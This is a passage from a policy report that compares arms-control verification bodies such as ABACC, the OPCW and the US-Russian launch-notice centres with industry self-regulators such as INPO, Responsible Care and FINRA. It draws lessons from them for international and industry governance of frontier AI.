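| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | 1988 | A round-the-clock watch in each capital, at that government's expense | Send and receive notices | Launch notices continued; most others stopped |
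| Joint Verification Experiment | 1988 | Temporary teams | Measured one nuclear test in each country | Finished its task within months |
| Iran nuclear deal | 2015 | IAEA inspectors, at about €9 million a year | Inspections, and a joint commission for disputes | The United States left in 2018 |

### Two conventions with one purpose

The chemical and biological conventions each ban a whole class of weapon, and nearly every state belongs to both. Only the chemical convention has inspectors, who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. They watch members destroy their declared stocks and visit ordinary chemical plants to check that nobody is making banned substances. A member that suspects another of breaking the ban can also demand an inspection at short notice, though none has ever done so.

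For thirty years the Biological Weapons Convention had no permanent staff. In 2006 members created an Implementation Support Unit of three people, and in 2022 they agreed to add a fourth. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, uses the unit as its example of a secretariat that has a limited mandate and mainly helps members carry out a treaty. The unit organises meetings and collects the yearly declarations that members are supposed to send about their laboratories. Many members send nothing, and the unit has no power to check what the others send.

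Both conventions have remained in force despite serious violations. The Soviet Union joined the biological convention and then built the largest germ-weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and the convention had no inspectors to investigate. President Boris Yeltsin admitted what had happened only in 1992. Members then spent six years negotiating a system of inspections, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspectors would miss determined cheats while exposing American biodefence work and commercial secrets.

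The chemical convention has also had setbacks. In 2002 the United States led a successful campaign to remove the OPCW's first director-general. Syria joined in 2013, gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and then kept using chemical weapons. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of the joint OPCW-UN investigation into who was responsible for the attacks. The following year members voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify those responsible itself. Russia could not block this because the convention allows decisions by a two-thirds majority. Members of the biological convention decide by consensus, so a single government can block such a change.

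The two conventions have had very different results. By July 2023 the OPCW had verified the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. Nobody can give a comparable figure for biological weapons. But the chemical inspectors did not find Russia's undeclared Novichok nerve agents before attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, although the OPCW confirmed afterwards what the poison was.

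The chemical and biological conventions have both lasted, but the chemical one, with 500 staff, has done more than the biological one, with four. Organisation explains only part of that difference. Chemical weapons are easier to inspect for because they are stored in bunkers by the tonne, whereas a weapons programme can regrow bacteria from a vial, and the same fermenters make vaccines. Governments also wrote the biological convention while the Soviet Union was refusing foreign inspectors, and the chemical one just after the Cold War had ended.

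### How Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil were military rivals with secretive nuclear programmes for much of the 1970s and 1980s. In July 1991 they signed an agreement to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes, and created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) to verify compliance. A commission of four, two from each country, directs the agency. Its secretariat in Rio de Janeiro has six Argentine and six Brazilian officers, and the top two, one from each country, swap jobs every year.

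The system works like this:

1. Each nuclear plant counts its material and reports to its national authority, which passes the figures to the agency.
2. The secretariat compares the new figures with earlier ones and plans the year's inspections.
3. It calls in inspectors from a pool that both governments have nominated. Argentines inspect Brazilian plants and Brazilians inspect Argentine ones.
4. The inspectors compare the records with what is in the plant. They measure and sample the material, put seals on containers and check the surveillance cameras. Some visits come with little or no warning.
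5. The secretariat judges whether the evidence matches the declarations and reports to the commission.

The inspectors work for ABACC part-time and spend most of the year in their own country's nuclear industry. ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) points out that this makes them better at the job. It also gives each country specialists who know the other's plants at first hand. If Brazil's government wanted to know whether Argentina was cheating, it could ask Brazilians who had recently been inside Argentine plants.

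The IAEA's role guards against the risk that Argentina and Brazil agree to overlook each other's violations. In December 1991 the two countries, ABACC and the IAEA signed the Quadripartite Agreement, which came into force in March 1994. Under it, the IAEA also inspects both countries and draws its own conclusions. The two agencies usually inspect together and share equipment, and ABACC's inspectors coordinate the joint visits. According to a timeline in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the arrangement is the technical equivalent of full IAEA safeguards. Argentina and Brazil accepted it before either had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they had long denounced as discriminatory.

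The system has also handled a dispute over secrecy. In 2004 Brazil refused to let IAEA inspectors see the centrifuges at its new enrichment plant at Resende, saying it had to protect the design. Brazil and the IAEA then reached a compromise. Panels hid most of the machines while inspectors checked the uranium going in and coming out, which let them account for the material without learning how the centrifuges worked.

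ABACC has survived every change of government in Brazil and Argentina since 1991. Brazil impeached two presidents, Fernando Collor in 1992 and Dilma Rousseff in 2016, and moved from the left to the far right under Jair Bolsonaro and back. Argentina's financial system collapsed in 2001, several presidents followed one another within weeks, and power later alternated between Peronists and their opponents. By the end of 2023, Brazil's president was the left-wing Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, and Argentina's was Javier Milei, a libertarian who had called Lula a corrupt communist.

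The quarrel between Lula and Milei did not reduce ABACC's inspections. According to its own reports, ABACC made 108 inspections in 2023 and 112 in 2024, the first full year in which both presidents were in office. The time inspectors spent on site rose by 60 per cent, from 340 to 543 inspector-days. Most of the extra time was spent watching Brazil move spent fuel into dry storage at the Angra 2 power station, so the rise does not indicate growing political support. But ABACC is clearly alive by Gray's test of meetings and output.

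ABACC has survived political shocks, but none of these governments seriously tried to build a bomb, so it has not been tested on the problem it exists to deal with. Milei and Lula, for example, disliked each other but had no quarrel over uranium.

### The line between Washington and Moscow

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers are two offices, one in the US State Department and one in the Russian defence ministry. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set them up in September 1987 and opened them in 1988. Their staff exchange messages about weapons day and night, using agreed formats, so that neither side mistakes a test for an attack. They do not negotiate or inspect anything.

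In May 1988 the two governments agreed to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, and to give the launch and impact areas. They used the same centres to send notices under later treaties. New START, which took effect in 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, added inspections, a full exchange of data every six months, and notices whenever a weapon moved or changed status. It also had its own commission, which met at least twice a year. By February 2023 the two sides had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notices under the treaty.

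Russia suspended New START that month, a year after invading Ukraine. On 29 March, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said Russia would stop all notifications, including test warnings, according to Interfax's *All forms of New START notifications, including test launch warnings, suspended*. A day later he reversed himself and said Russia would keep announcing missile tests under the 1988 agreement, according to AP's *Russia to keep missile test notices under Cold War-era deal* (2023).

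In response, the United States began withholding detailed figures on its arsenal in March, according to the Arms Control Association's *World Faults Russia’s New START Suspension*. From 1 June it also stopped telling Russia where its missiles and launchers were, but said it would keep to the 1988 agreement, China Daily reported.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, describes how Washington never formally answered a Russian offer to observe the limits for another year. The launch notices continued all the same:

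| What the two sides exchanged | Basis | After the 2023 suspension | After New START expired |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspections | New START | None; they had not resumed since a pause for the pandemic in 2020 | None |
| Six-monthly data on forces | New START | Russia stopped, then the United States withheld its detailed data | None |
| Notices of where weapons were and their status | New START | Russia stopped by March, the United States in June | None |
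| Warnings of ballistic missile launches | 1988 agreement | Continued | Continued, according to Russian officials |

The United States tested a Minuteman III missile on 3 March 2026, and Ryabkov confirmed that Washington had given notice, according to the Turkish defence magazine C4Defence. He also said the 1988 agreement was working (RIA Novosti, *Соглашение с США об уведомлениях о пусках ракет работает, заявил Рябков*, 2026). When Russia tested its heavy Sarmat missile in May, the Kremlin said it had notified the United States and other countries (Vedomosti, *Песков*, 2026). In August the United States and 40 other countries called for at least 24 hours' notice of such launches. The Russian foreign ministry dismissed the appeal as legally unsound but said Russia already exchanges these notices with the United States (RT, *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках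 ракет*, 2026).

All of this comes from Russian officials, some of it through state media. Their statements are good evidence about the American notices, because Russia received them and had little reason to make the United States look good, but weaker evidence about Russia's own notices.

Whether the notices continued depended on what they were for. Russia and the United States kept those that also protected the sender and gave up those that mainly reassured the other side. A launch warning protects the country that sends it, because a rival that mistakes a test for an attack may fire back. Data on the location of missiles helps a rival to count them and perhaps to target them. The centres' permanent staff do not explain why the launch warnings continued, because the same staff, using the same lines, had handled the New START notices that stopped.

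The staff may still have made it easier to keep the surviving notices going, since nobody had to set up a new channel in the middle of a war. Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now* also notes that neither the centres nor the older hotline was created as part of a formal treaty, so they didn't end when a treaty did. But capacity for anything more ambitious is shrinking. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports funding cuts at the State Department and in other offices that would have to negotiate and carry out a successor to New START.

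### One measurement, made together

In the year the centres opened, American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion on the other's territory. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had never ratified it because it doubted it could tell how large Soviet tests were. The Reagan administration had alleged that Moscow had probably exceeded the limit.

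Soviet experts wanted to rely on distant seismometers and estimate an explosion's size from the shaking of the ground. The Americans preferred to lower a cable into a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads through the rock, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the explosion's size.

In the Joint Verification Experiment, each side tried its methods at the other's test site. American and Soviet teams measured a test in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and another at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 14 September. Geology was a large part of the problem, because the rock under Semipalatinsk carries seismic waves more efficiently than the rock under Nevada, so a formula based on Nevada made Soviet tests look bigger than they were. Some scientists had been saying this for years, and the joint measurements gave both governments figures they could trust. In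 1990 the two countries signed new verification rules, and the treaty finally came into force that December.

The experiment had no secretariat and no plan to continue, yet within months it had helped settle a 14-year-old dispute. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, cite it as a case of intense rivals working together on verification in a way that helped later agreements. A standing body would have added little, because the question had an answer and the team was no longer needed once both sides had it. But the scientists depended on negotiators who were already meeting in Geneva, so the experiment doesn't show that a joint team can start without existing talks.

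The shared measurement also made each side's evidence more believable to the other, which lowered the risk of a false alarm.

### Why inspectors did not save the Iran deal

The nuclear deal of July 2015 subjected Iran to some of the most intrusive inspections any country has ever accepted. Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union to limit its uranium enrichment and stockpile in return for relief from sanctions. IAEA inspectors could monitor the enrichment plants every day. If Iran refused them access to a suspicious site, a joint commission of the eight participants could decide the matter with five votes, so Iran, Russia and China together could not block a visit. The process could take no more than 24 days.

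The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's main limits, apart from two small overruns on heavy water. President Donald Trump still withdrew the United States from the deal on 8 May 2018. He objected that the limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups in the region. Inspectors could not resolve these objections, because none of them concerned whether Iran was cheating.

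Iran stayed within the deal's limits for about another year, then began to exceed them in July 2019, and in 2021 it ended the additional inspections. The joint commission kept meeting without the United States, but it could not restore the sanctions relief that had persuaded Iran to sign. UN sanctions returned in September 2025, after Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites. In early 2026 the two countries launched a second campaign, which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Test Launches Unarmed ICBM with Two Reentry Vehicles* (2026) describes as partly intended to dismantle the nuclear programme.

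In terms of the model of repeated cooperation, the chance of detecting an Iranian violation was high, but this gave the US government no reason to stay once it had decided that the deal itself was bad. The monitoring was also one-sided, because inspectors verified what Iran did with its uranium while no comparable body verified whether the United States was delivering the economic benefits it had promised. ABACC's inspections run in both directions, so a government that ends them also loses information about the other country's nuclear activities. The United States gave up much less information by leaving the Iran deal, at least at first, because the inspectors stayed in Iran and kept publishing their reports.

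### Did they already agree?

The selection effect, in its simplest form, means that states build strong bodies only where they already agree. ABACC fits this well. Gonzalez, de Araujo and colleagues (2024), who are on the agency's staff, describe it as the result of confidence building between the two countries. As part of that process, the countries signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980, when generals still ruled both, and their presidents visited each other's secret plants later in the decade. According to Nuclear Engineering International's timeline, reciprocal inspections began under a joint declaration of November 1990, eight months before the two governments created the agency.

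The chemical convention also fits, since governments agreed on it after the Cold War, when the United States and Russia both wanted to get rid of their ageing stocks. The biological convention got no inspectors because important members never wanted them.

The explanation is too strong if taken literally, though. The United States and Iran had had no diplomatic relations for 35 years when they agreed to the most intrusive inspections in the table. The Americans and Soviets set up the risk reduction centres while aiming thousands of warheads at each other. In each case the two sides agreed on one narrow issue despite disagreeing about nearly everything else. The Iran deal shows that a strong body may need little agreement at the start, but that it is vulnerable if the agreement extends no further than the governments in office. Most members of the US Congress opposed the deal in 2015, and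 Trump campaigned against it the following year.

A better version of the selection argument is that these bodies last as long as each member still wants the specific thing they provide. Launch warnings continued during a war because members still wanted them, while New START's data exchanges stopped when a member no longer did. On this evidence, a permanent organisation does more for vitality than for durability. The OPCW's staff and voting rules allowed a majority to respond to Syria over Russia's objections, while the members of the biological convention have been arguing about verification since the 1990s. No case in the table clearly shows a staff saving an arrangement that a leading member wanted to end. But the table covers only seven well-known cases, and rivals may well have considered and abandoned other bodies that would change these conclusions.

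### The nuclear and chemical models for AI

Scholars have suggested many of these bodies as models for AI. *International AI Institutions* reviews 49 proposals for new international organisations and 35 existing bodies that supporters of such proposals commonly cite. Belfield (2024) makes one of the most detailed proposals in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. He suggests an International AI Agency with a double mandate like the IAEA's, which would share the benefits of AI and check that countries were regulating their developers properly. The agency would grow out of the network of government AI institutes, first testing models jointly and eventually inspecting data centres. Under a companion agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, only countries that passed the agency's checks could import the most advanced chips.

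Belfield thinks the nuclear comparison works because training a frontier model depends on physical equipment: enormous data centres, which are hard to hide, and chips that very few companies can make. He points out that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three firms, whereas each of the sensitive goods covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Inspectors might therefore find AI easier to track than nuclear equipment.

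The comparison is weaker on what inspectors would measure. IAEA safeguards use a fixed unit, the "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of material a country would need for one bomb. For plutonium it is 8 kilograms. The nearest equivalent for AI is a threshold of computing power, such as the 10²⁶ operations that some regulators have used to decide which training runs deserve scrutiny. Belfield expects this threshold to rise. He also admits that his proposals would be much less compelling if developers found far more efficient algorithms or learned to spread training across many sites. Another difference is that a thief can copy a finished model, whereas every additional bomb requires more plutonium.

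Secrecy is a second difficulty. The policy institute Chatham House argues that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and training processes. It also argues that the United States has no incentive to restrain its industry through an international agreement. Bucknall and colleagues add that joint testing for dangerous capabilities could leak information about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They consider research on verification methods and shared protocols a safer place for rivals to start.

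The panels at Resende offer a partial answer, because inspectors there can follow the uranium without seeing the centrifuges. For AI, the equivalent would be to check how a data centre uses its chips without looking at the model. Belfield mentions one way to do this, in which an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers too slowly may be busy with an undeclared training run, and the auditor learns nothing about what it is computing. Testers would still need access to the model to find out whether it was dangerous.

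Some kinds of cooperation avoid most of these difficulties. In the early 1960s, according to Bucknall and colleagues, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the weapons. Launch notices require no inspection either. The AI incident channel that the United States announced with China in September 2026 resembles the risk reduction centres more than the IAEA.

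The last objection is that private companies build most frontier models, whereas governments own nuclear arsenals. Chatham House says that regulators lack the computing power, expertise and legal authority to evaluate these models independently, so they depend on what companies report or on access that companies grant voluntarily.

The chemical convention shows that privately owned plants can be inspected. OPCW inspectors have visited thousands of commercial plants, and the American chemical industry helped design the procedures and lobbied for ratification. But those companies had to prove that they were not making something almost none of them wanted to sell. When the negotiators on biological weapons proposed visits to pharmaceutical plants, where the commercial secrets were more valuable, American drug companies resisted. Companies would have to accept even more under an agreement on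 frontier AI, since inspectors would be examining the product on which their whole business depends.

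## Industry safety bodies since 1979, and how firms' incentives differ from states'

American electricity companies have inspected one another's nuclear plants since the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where one of two reactors partly melted on 28 March 1979. Little radiation escaped, but the accident damaged public trust in every nuclear plant, including well-run ones. Later that year, although no law required it, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta to check and advise all of them.

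INPO is a self-regulatory organisation. Such bodies are run by an industry and set and check rules for their own members, sometimes under state supervision. The government's regulator is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO. Members elect the board every year, and in 2007 the directors were 12 chief executives and two presidents of member utilities, according to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*.

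### How INPO inspects a plant

About every two years, a team of INPO employees and operators on loan from other utilities spends roughly two weeks at each plant. They observe crews at work, review maintenance records and compare what they find with practice at the best plants. After the visit, INPO grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. Between visits, it monitors the plant's operating data.

INPO does not publish plants' grades, but the chief executives see one another's at a closed annual meeting. An executive whose plant has a poor grade has to face the peers best able to judge why.

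The grades also affect insurance. The utilities jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which takes INPO's findings into account when it sets premiums. Camacho describes INPO's standards as a key reference for insurers deciding whether to cover a reactor. Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, argues that it would be nearly impossible to insure a plant outside INPO. If so, membership is formally voluntary, but a utility effectively needs it to keep its reactors running.

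Devanney believes insurance also explains why the utilities acted so fast in 1979. Under the Price-Anderson Act, all reactor owners must contribute if one plant's accident costs more than that plant's own liability cover. But at the time the law capped the contribution at $5 million per reactor, which was small compared with the cost of an idle plant. The cap is now more than $150 million, so shared liability better explains why utilities stay than why they joined.

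INPO has the backing of the NRC, which can order a plant to shut down. In 1987 the NRC closed Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years. Early in 1988 it took its complaints directly to the directors of the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, and the company's chairman and president both left within months. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that INPO had by then given the NRC its own assessment of a plant twice, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

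### Why the utilities stayed

*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, is the best-known history of INPO. Its title comes from INPO's founding chairman, who told Rees that after Three Mile Island "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." An accident at one plant could close all the others, so each utility had a selfish reason to care how other utilities ran their reactors. Rees argues that this common danger produced a shared professional morality, backed by peer pressure.

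He does not think peer pressure was enough. As King and Lenox summarise his argument, three other conditions helped. The industry had few companies, so each could watch the rest. Regulation limited competition between them, so a utility lost little by telling others how it had solved a problem. And INPO could call on the NRC, the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", if a member refused to improve.

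INPO has since outlasted the second of these conditions. From the 1990s, many American states opened their electricity markets to competition, and some nuclear plants began competing to sell power. The utilities stayed in INPO anyway, perhaps partly because running plants well saves money. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, and Camacho cites 1998 research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology linking INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power.

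No American reactor has melted down since 1979, but it is hard to say how much INPO contributed to this. The NRC tightened its own rules after the accident, and operators have had decades to learn. INPO has also missed problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole almost through the lid of the reactor vessel. Neither INPO's visits nor the NRC's inspections had caught it.

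INPO may soon lose part of its backing. In June 2025 President Trump fired an NRC commissioner, a first in the agency's history. ProPublica counted 443 people leaving the agency and 57 joining between late January 2025 and mid-February 2026. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, has defended plans for fewer inspections partly by pointing to the industry's own safety culture, and he told Camacho that INPO's process is far more intrusive than the NRC's. That may well be true, but on Rees's account INPO could be intrusive because the NRC was strong.

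New companies are a second test. Of the nine firms in a government pilot programme for advanced reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Another, Oklo, hoped to join that year. An adviser to a third said it was too early to commit before the NRC had decided how to oversee very small reactors. Firms that have never run a plant haven't seen the savings, and some of them regard INPO as more red tape. INPO has no hold over these firms, but an accident at one of their reactors could still damage the older companies.

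### The same model without a world regulator

The American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) describes how the nuclear industry founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster to share good practice and lessons from accidents. Operators from East and West met in Moscow in 1989 to set it up, with regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo. The Moscow centre kept operating after the Soviet Union dissolved. Like INPO, WANO sends teams of experienced operators to inspect members' plants and keeps their reports confidential.

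WANO has much less power than INPO. No world regulator can close a plant that WANO criticises, and no single insurer covers all of its members. Tokyo Electric Power was a member when a tsunami wrecked its Fukushima plant in 2011. WANO's reviews had dealt mainly with how operators ran their plants, and paid little attention to whether the design could withstand such a wave. Its members then agreed to more frequent reviews with a wider scope. Like INPO's founders, they learned from a disaster, but they had accepted the gap in the reviews until then.

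### Responsible Care and its missing penalties

American chemical companies also had reason to fear being blamed for one another's accidents. In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent, and people who lived more than a few miles from a plant did not distinguish one company from another. Jennifer Nash, who studies voluntary environmental codes, points out that trade associations have imposed such codes only in industries that the public distrusts.

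By October 1989 the main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, had adopted Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. The programme had ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes required a company to have, for example, a programme for reducing waste, but did not specify how much waste to cut. Each company graded itself every year and submitted the result, signed by its chief executive. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but at the time of King and Lenox's study it had never done so.

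To test whether the programme reduced pollution, King and Lenox used a public register in which American factories report their toxic chemical releases. They followed 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by danger, based on the smallest spill of each that firms must report to the government, so a pound of the most toxic chemicals counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of the mildest. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally release in each branch of the industry each year. A plant's score was the difference between its actual releases and this estimate, and a firm's score was the average for its plants, weighted by size.

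The firms that joined were larger and better known than the others, and dirtier than other firms in the same line of business. After 1990 they improved more slowly, by 0.045 points a year (standard error 0.014). The gap was statistically clear but small, given that annual changes had a standard deviation of about 0.4. It was no longer significant when King and Lenox compared firms only with themselves before and after joining or leaving. That test is weak, because membership changed little, from 130 firms in 1990 to 160 in 1996.

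King and Lenox also compared how fast firms cut emissions before and after the programme began. In their main firm-level estimate, non-members' annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points from 1990, while members' rose by only about 2. They conclude that members were improving no faster than before. In their plant-level estimates, members also sped up, by 6 to 11 points, but still by less than non-members. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. Lenox later attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

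The result may partly reflect how firms reported, since members would have looked dirtier at the start if they reported more carefully. But according to a separate estimate for 1988 to 2001, which accounts for which firms chose to join, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent. King and Lenox's suggested explanation is that a firm with a bad record gains the most from a respectable label, and once it has the label, outsiders have less reason to press it to improve.

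The results for accidents are different. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69 per cent. A second method, matching members with similar non-members, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The true effect is therefore very uncertain, but both estimates favour the programme. It would make sense for companies to try harder to prevent accidents than to cut routine emissions, because an explosion is much more likely than a slow solvent leak to make the news and hurt the whole industry.

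Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), used share prices to measure how much an accident at one chemical firm harmed others. The damage to other firms' shares grew after Bhopal and fell once Responsible Care existed. Members could get this protection from one another's accidents whether or not they polluted less, which helps explain why the programme lasted.

### What outside auditors changed

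King and Lenox thought that sanctions from informed outsiders might be needed, and the industry adopted part of this idea. In 2002 the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, announced that independent auditors would have to certify every member. Certification began in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete it. Auditors had to visit headquarters and a sample of plants, and companies had to publish performance data, as Quality Digest explains. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King says that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox directly helped to improve the programme.

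Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. On average, they found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on accidents either. Serious accidents are rare, so that study could have missed a modest improvement.

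The auditors were independent, but they checked whether a company had a system for setting and reviewing goals, so a company with modest goals could pass if its system was good. INPO's teams, by contrast, watch people run the reactor and grade how well they do it.

### A self-regulator that brokers cannot leave

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) supervises American stockbrokers. It is a private non-profit company, but brokers have little choice about joining. Its legal basis is the Maloney Act of 1938, which lets an association of brokers register with the government's Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) if the association's rules meet certain standards. According to the Mercatus Center, an American research institute, the SEC worked with industry representatives on the law after an earlier system of industry codes had collapsed. FINRA (2023) says Congress deliberately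 chose to build on self-regulation instead of relying entirely on a federal agency.

A separate provision makes membership compulsory for most firms. A broker must belong to a registered association unless it trades only on an exchange it belongs to, according to an SEC rule in the Federal Register (2023). For ordinary brokers, FINRA is in practice the only such association, so expulsion usually ends a firm's business.

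FINRA gets its money from member fees and fines. In 2015 it had 3,500 employees and a budget of $1 billion, compared with 4,300 employees and $1.6 billion at the SEC, according to the Heritage Foundation (2017), a conservative think tank. FINRA writes rules, examines firms, and can fine, suspend or expel them. It imposed $94 million in fines in 2015.

The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its punishments. In November 2024 a federal appeals court went further, holding in a preliminary ruling that FINRA probably could not expel the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The judges worried that a private body was using government power without the government's control. Compulsory membership can therefore expose a standing institution to a legal risk that a voluntary one does not face, because a court may object to the compulsion itself.

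None of this guarantees good supervision. FINRA, its predecessor and the SEC examined Bernard Madoff's firm over the years without uncovering his enormous fraud, which collapsed in 2008.

### When competitors may cooperate

Competition law limits what firms can promise one another. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Article 101 of the European Union's main treaty has a similar rule. A safety motive is not a sufficient defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down a rule by a professional society that barred engineers from competing on price. The society had argued that cheap engineering would be dangerous, but the court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

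The law makes punishment especially difficult. If competitors jointly refuse to deal with a firm that breaks their code, they may be running an illegal boycott. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange for making its members cut their private telephone lines to a Texas broker without giving him a hearing. The ruling depended partly on the SEC having no power to review the exchange's decision. Courts have since given exchanges and brokers' associations more protection where the SEC supervises them, so FINRA can expel a member more confidently than a chemical association can. King and Lenox give competition law as one reason for Responsible Care's weak penalties.

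Regulators have reason to be suspicious when competitors cooperate on technical matters. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had used technical meetings to agree not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the arrangement. All three companies had the technology to do better, but their agreement removed the competitive pressure to use it.

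AI developers could probably exchange accident reports with few problems under these rules. An agreement to delay new models until every company had passed a test would raise many more, because competition might have brought those models to customers sooner. Governments can solve this by requiring the delay themselves or by supervising the body that does.

### Lasting is easier than being useful

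All four bodies have lasted for decades, but for different reasons.

| Body | Why members stay | Who can punish | Evidence of usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Insurance, shared danger, savings from better operation | Chief executives, insurers and the NRC | Better operation; effect on rare accidents hard to isolate |
| WANO | Access to other operators' experience | Mainly peers; national regulators vary | Learned from Fukushima, but only afterwards |
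| Responsible Care | Reputation and the trade association's other services | The association, which had never expelled anyone by 2000 | No sign of lower emissions; possibly fewer accidents |
| FINRA | Most brokers cannot trade without it | FINRA, under the SEC | Regular fines and expulsions; missed large frauds |

A shared reputation seems to have been enough to keep Responsible Care going, but not to make it useful. In the Tuck School's article, King lists three features of effective programmes: power over members that comes from outside the industry, impartial checks, and a forum for revising the rules. Responsible Care gained impartial checks in 2005 but not much outside power, and its emissions record did not change. INPO has both outside power and impartial checks, and its inspectors look at performance. This evidence is only suggestive, because there are so few cases and scholars tend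 to study the industry bodies that survived.

Critics of self-regulation worry that what works for the members may harm everyone else. The Heritage Foundation claims in *Reforming FINRA* that FINRA's rules have played a key role in the decline of small brokers. Fixed compliance costs do burden small firms more, though brokers have also merged for other reasons, such as the cost of technology. INPO faces a similar complaint because it developed its methods for large conventional reactors, and the new companies want to build small ones. It has invited them to join an advisory committee on how it should adapt.

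Industry bodies may also exist to limit government oversight. The chemical association was founded in 1872 to protect its members from harmful regulation. Yet the law kept growing under its Responsible Care programme. By 2002 laws and regulations covered 75 per cent of what the programme's original codes required, up from 13 per cent in 1988, according to an early conference paper by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013). Nobody knows how fast the law would have grown without the programme. Self-regulation is more clearly displacing government oversight in nuclear power, where the NRC plans, 47 years after Three Mile Island, to inspect less because INPO inspects so much. A planned standards authority for AI developers will also be suspected of trying to limit government oversight.

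### Firms and states compared

Nuclear utilities and nuclear-armed states both needed to know that their peers were keeping their promises, but firms' incentives differ from states' in several ways.

| | Firms | States |
|---|---|---|
| What cheating gains | Lower costs or an earlier product | Sometimes a military advantage, which is hard to price |
| Who can punish | Regulators, courts, insurers and customers | Other states, at some cost to themselves |
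| Cost of leaving | From mild embarrassment to closure | Usually a notice period and diplomatic damage |
| Time horizon | Investors' patience; bankruptcy or a takeover | Elections and coups, though the state itself goes on |
| Legal limits | Competition law | Sovereignty, so inspectors need consent |
| Shared reputation | Strong if outsiders cannot tell firms apart | Usually weak |

Shared reputation is probably the most underestimated difference between firms and states. Barnett and King cite research on car recalls which found that when Ford or Chrysler recalled a model, General Motors' shares lost more than the recalling company's. States rarely suffer this way. North Korea's bomb did not make anyone trust Brazil less, and it gave some of North Korea's neighbours an argument for having their own. A firm may therefore help improve a competitor's safety, as INPO's members do when they lend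 staff to INPO, while a state usually needs some other reason to help a rival.

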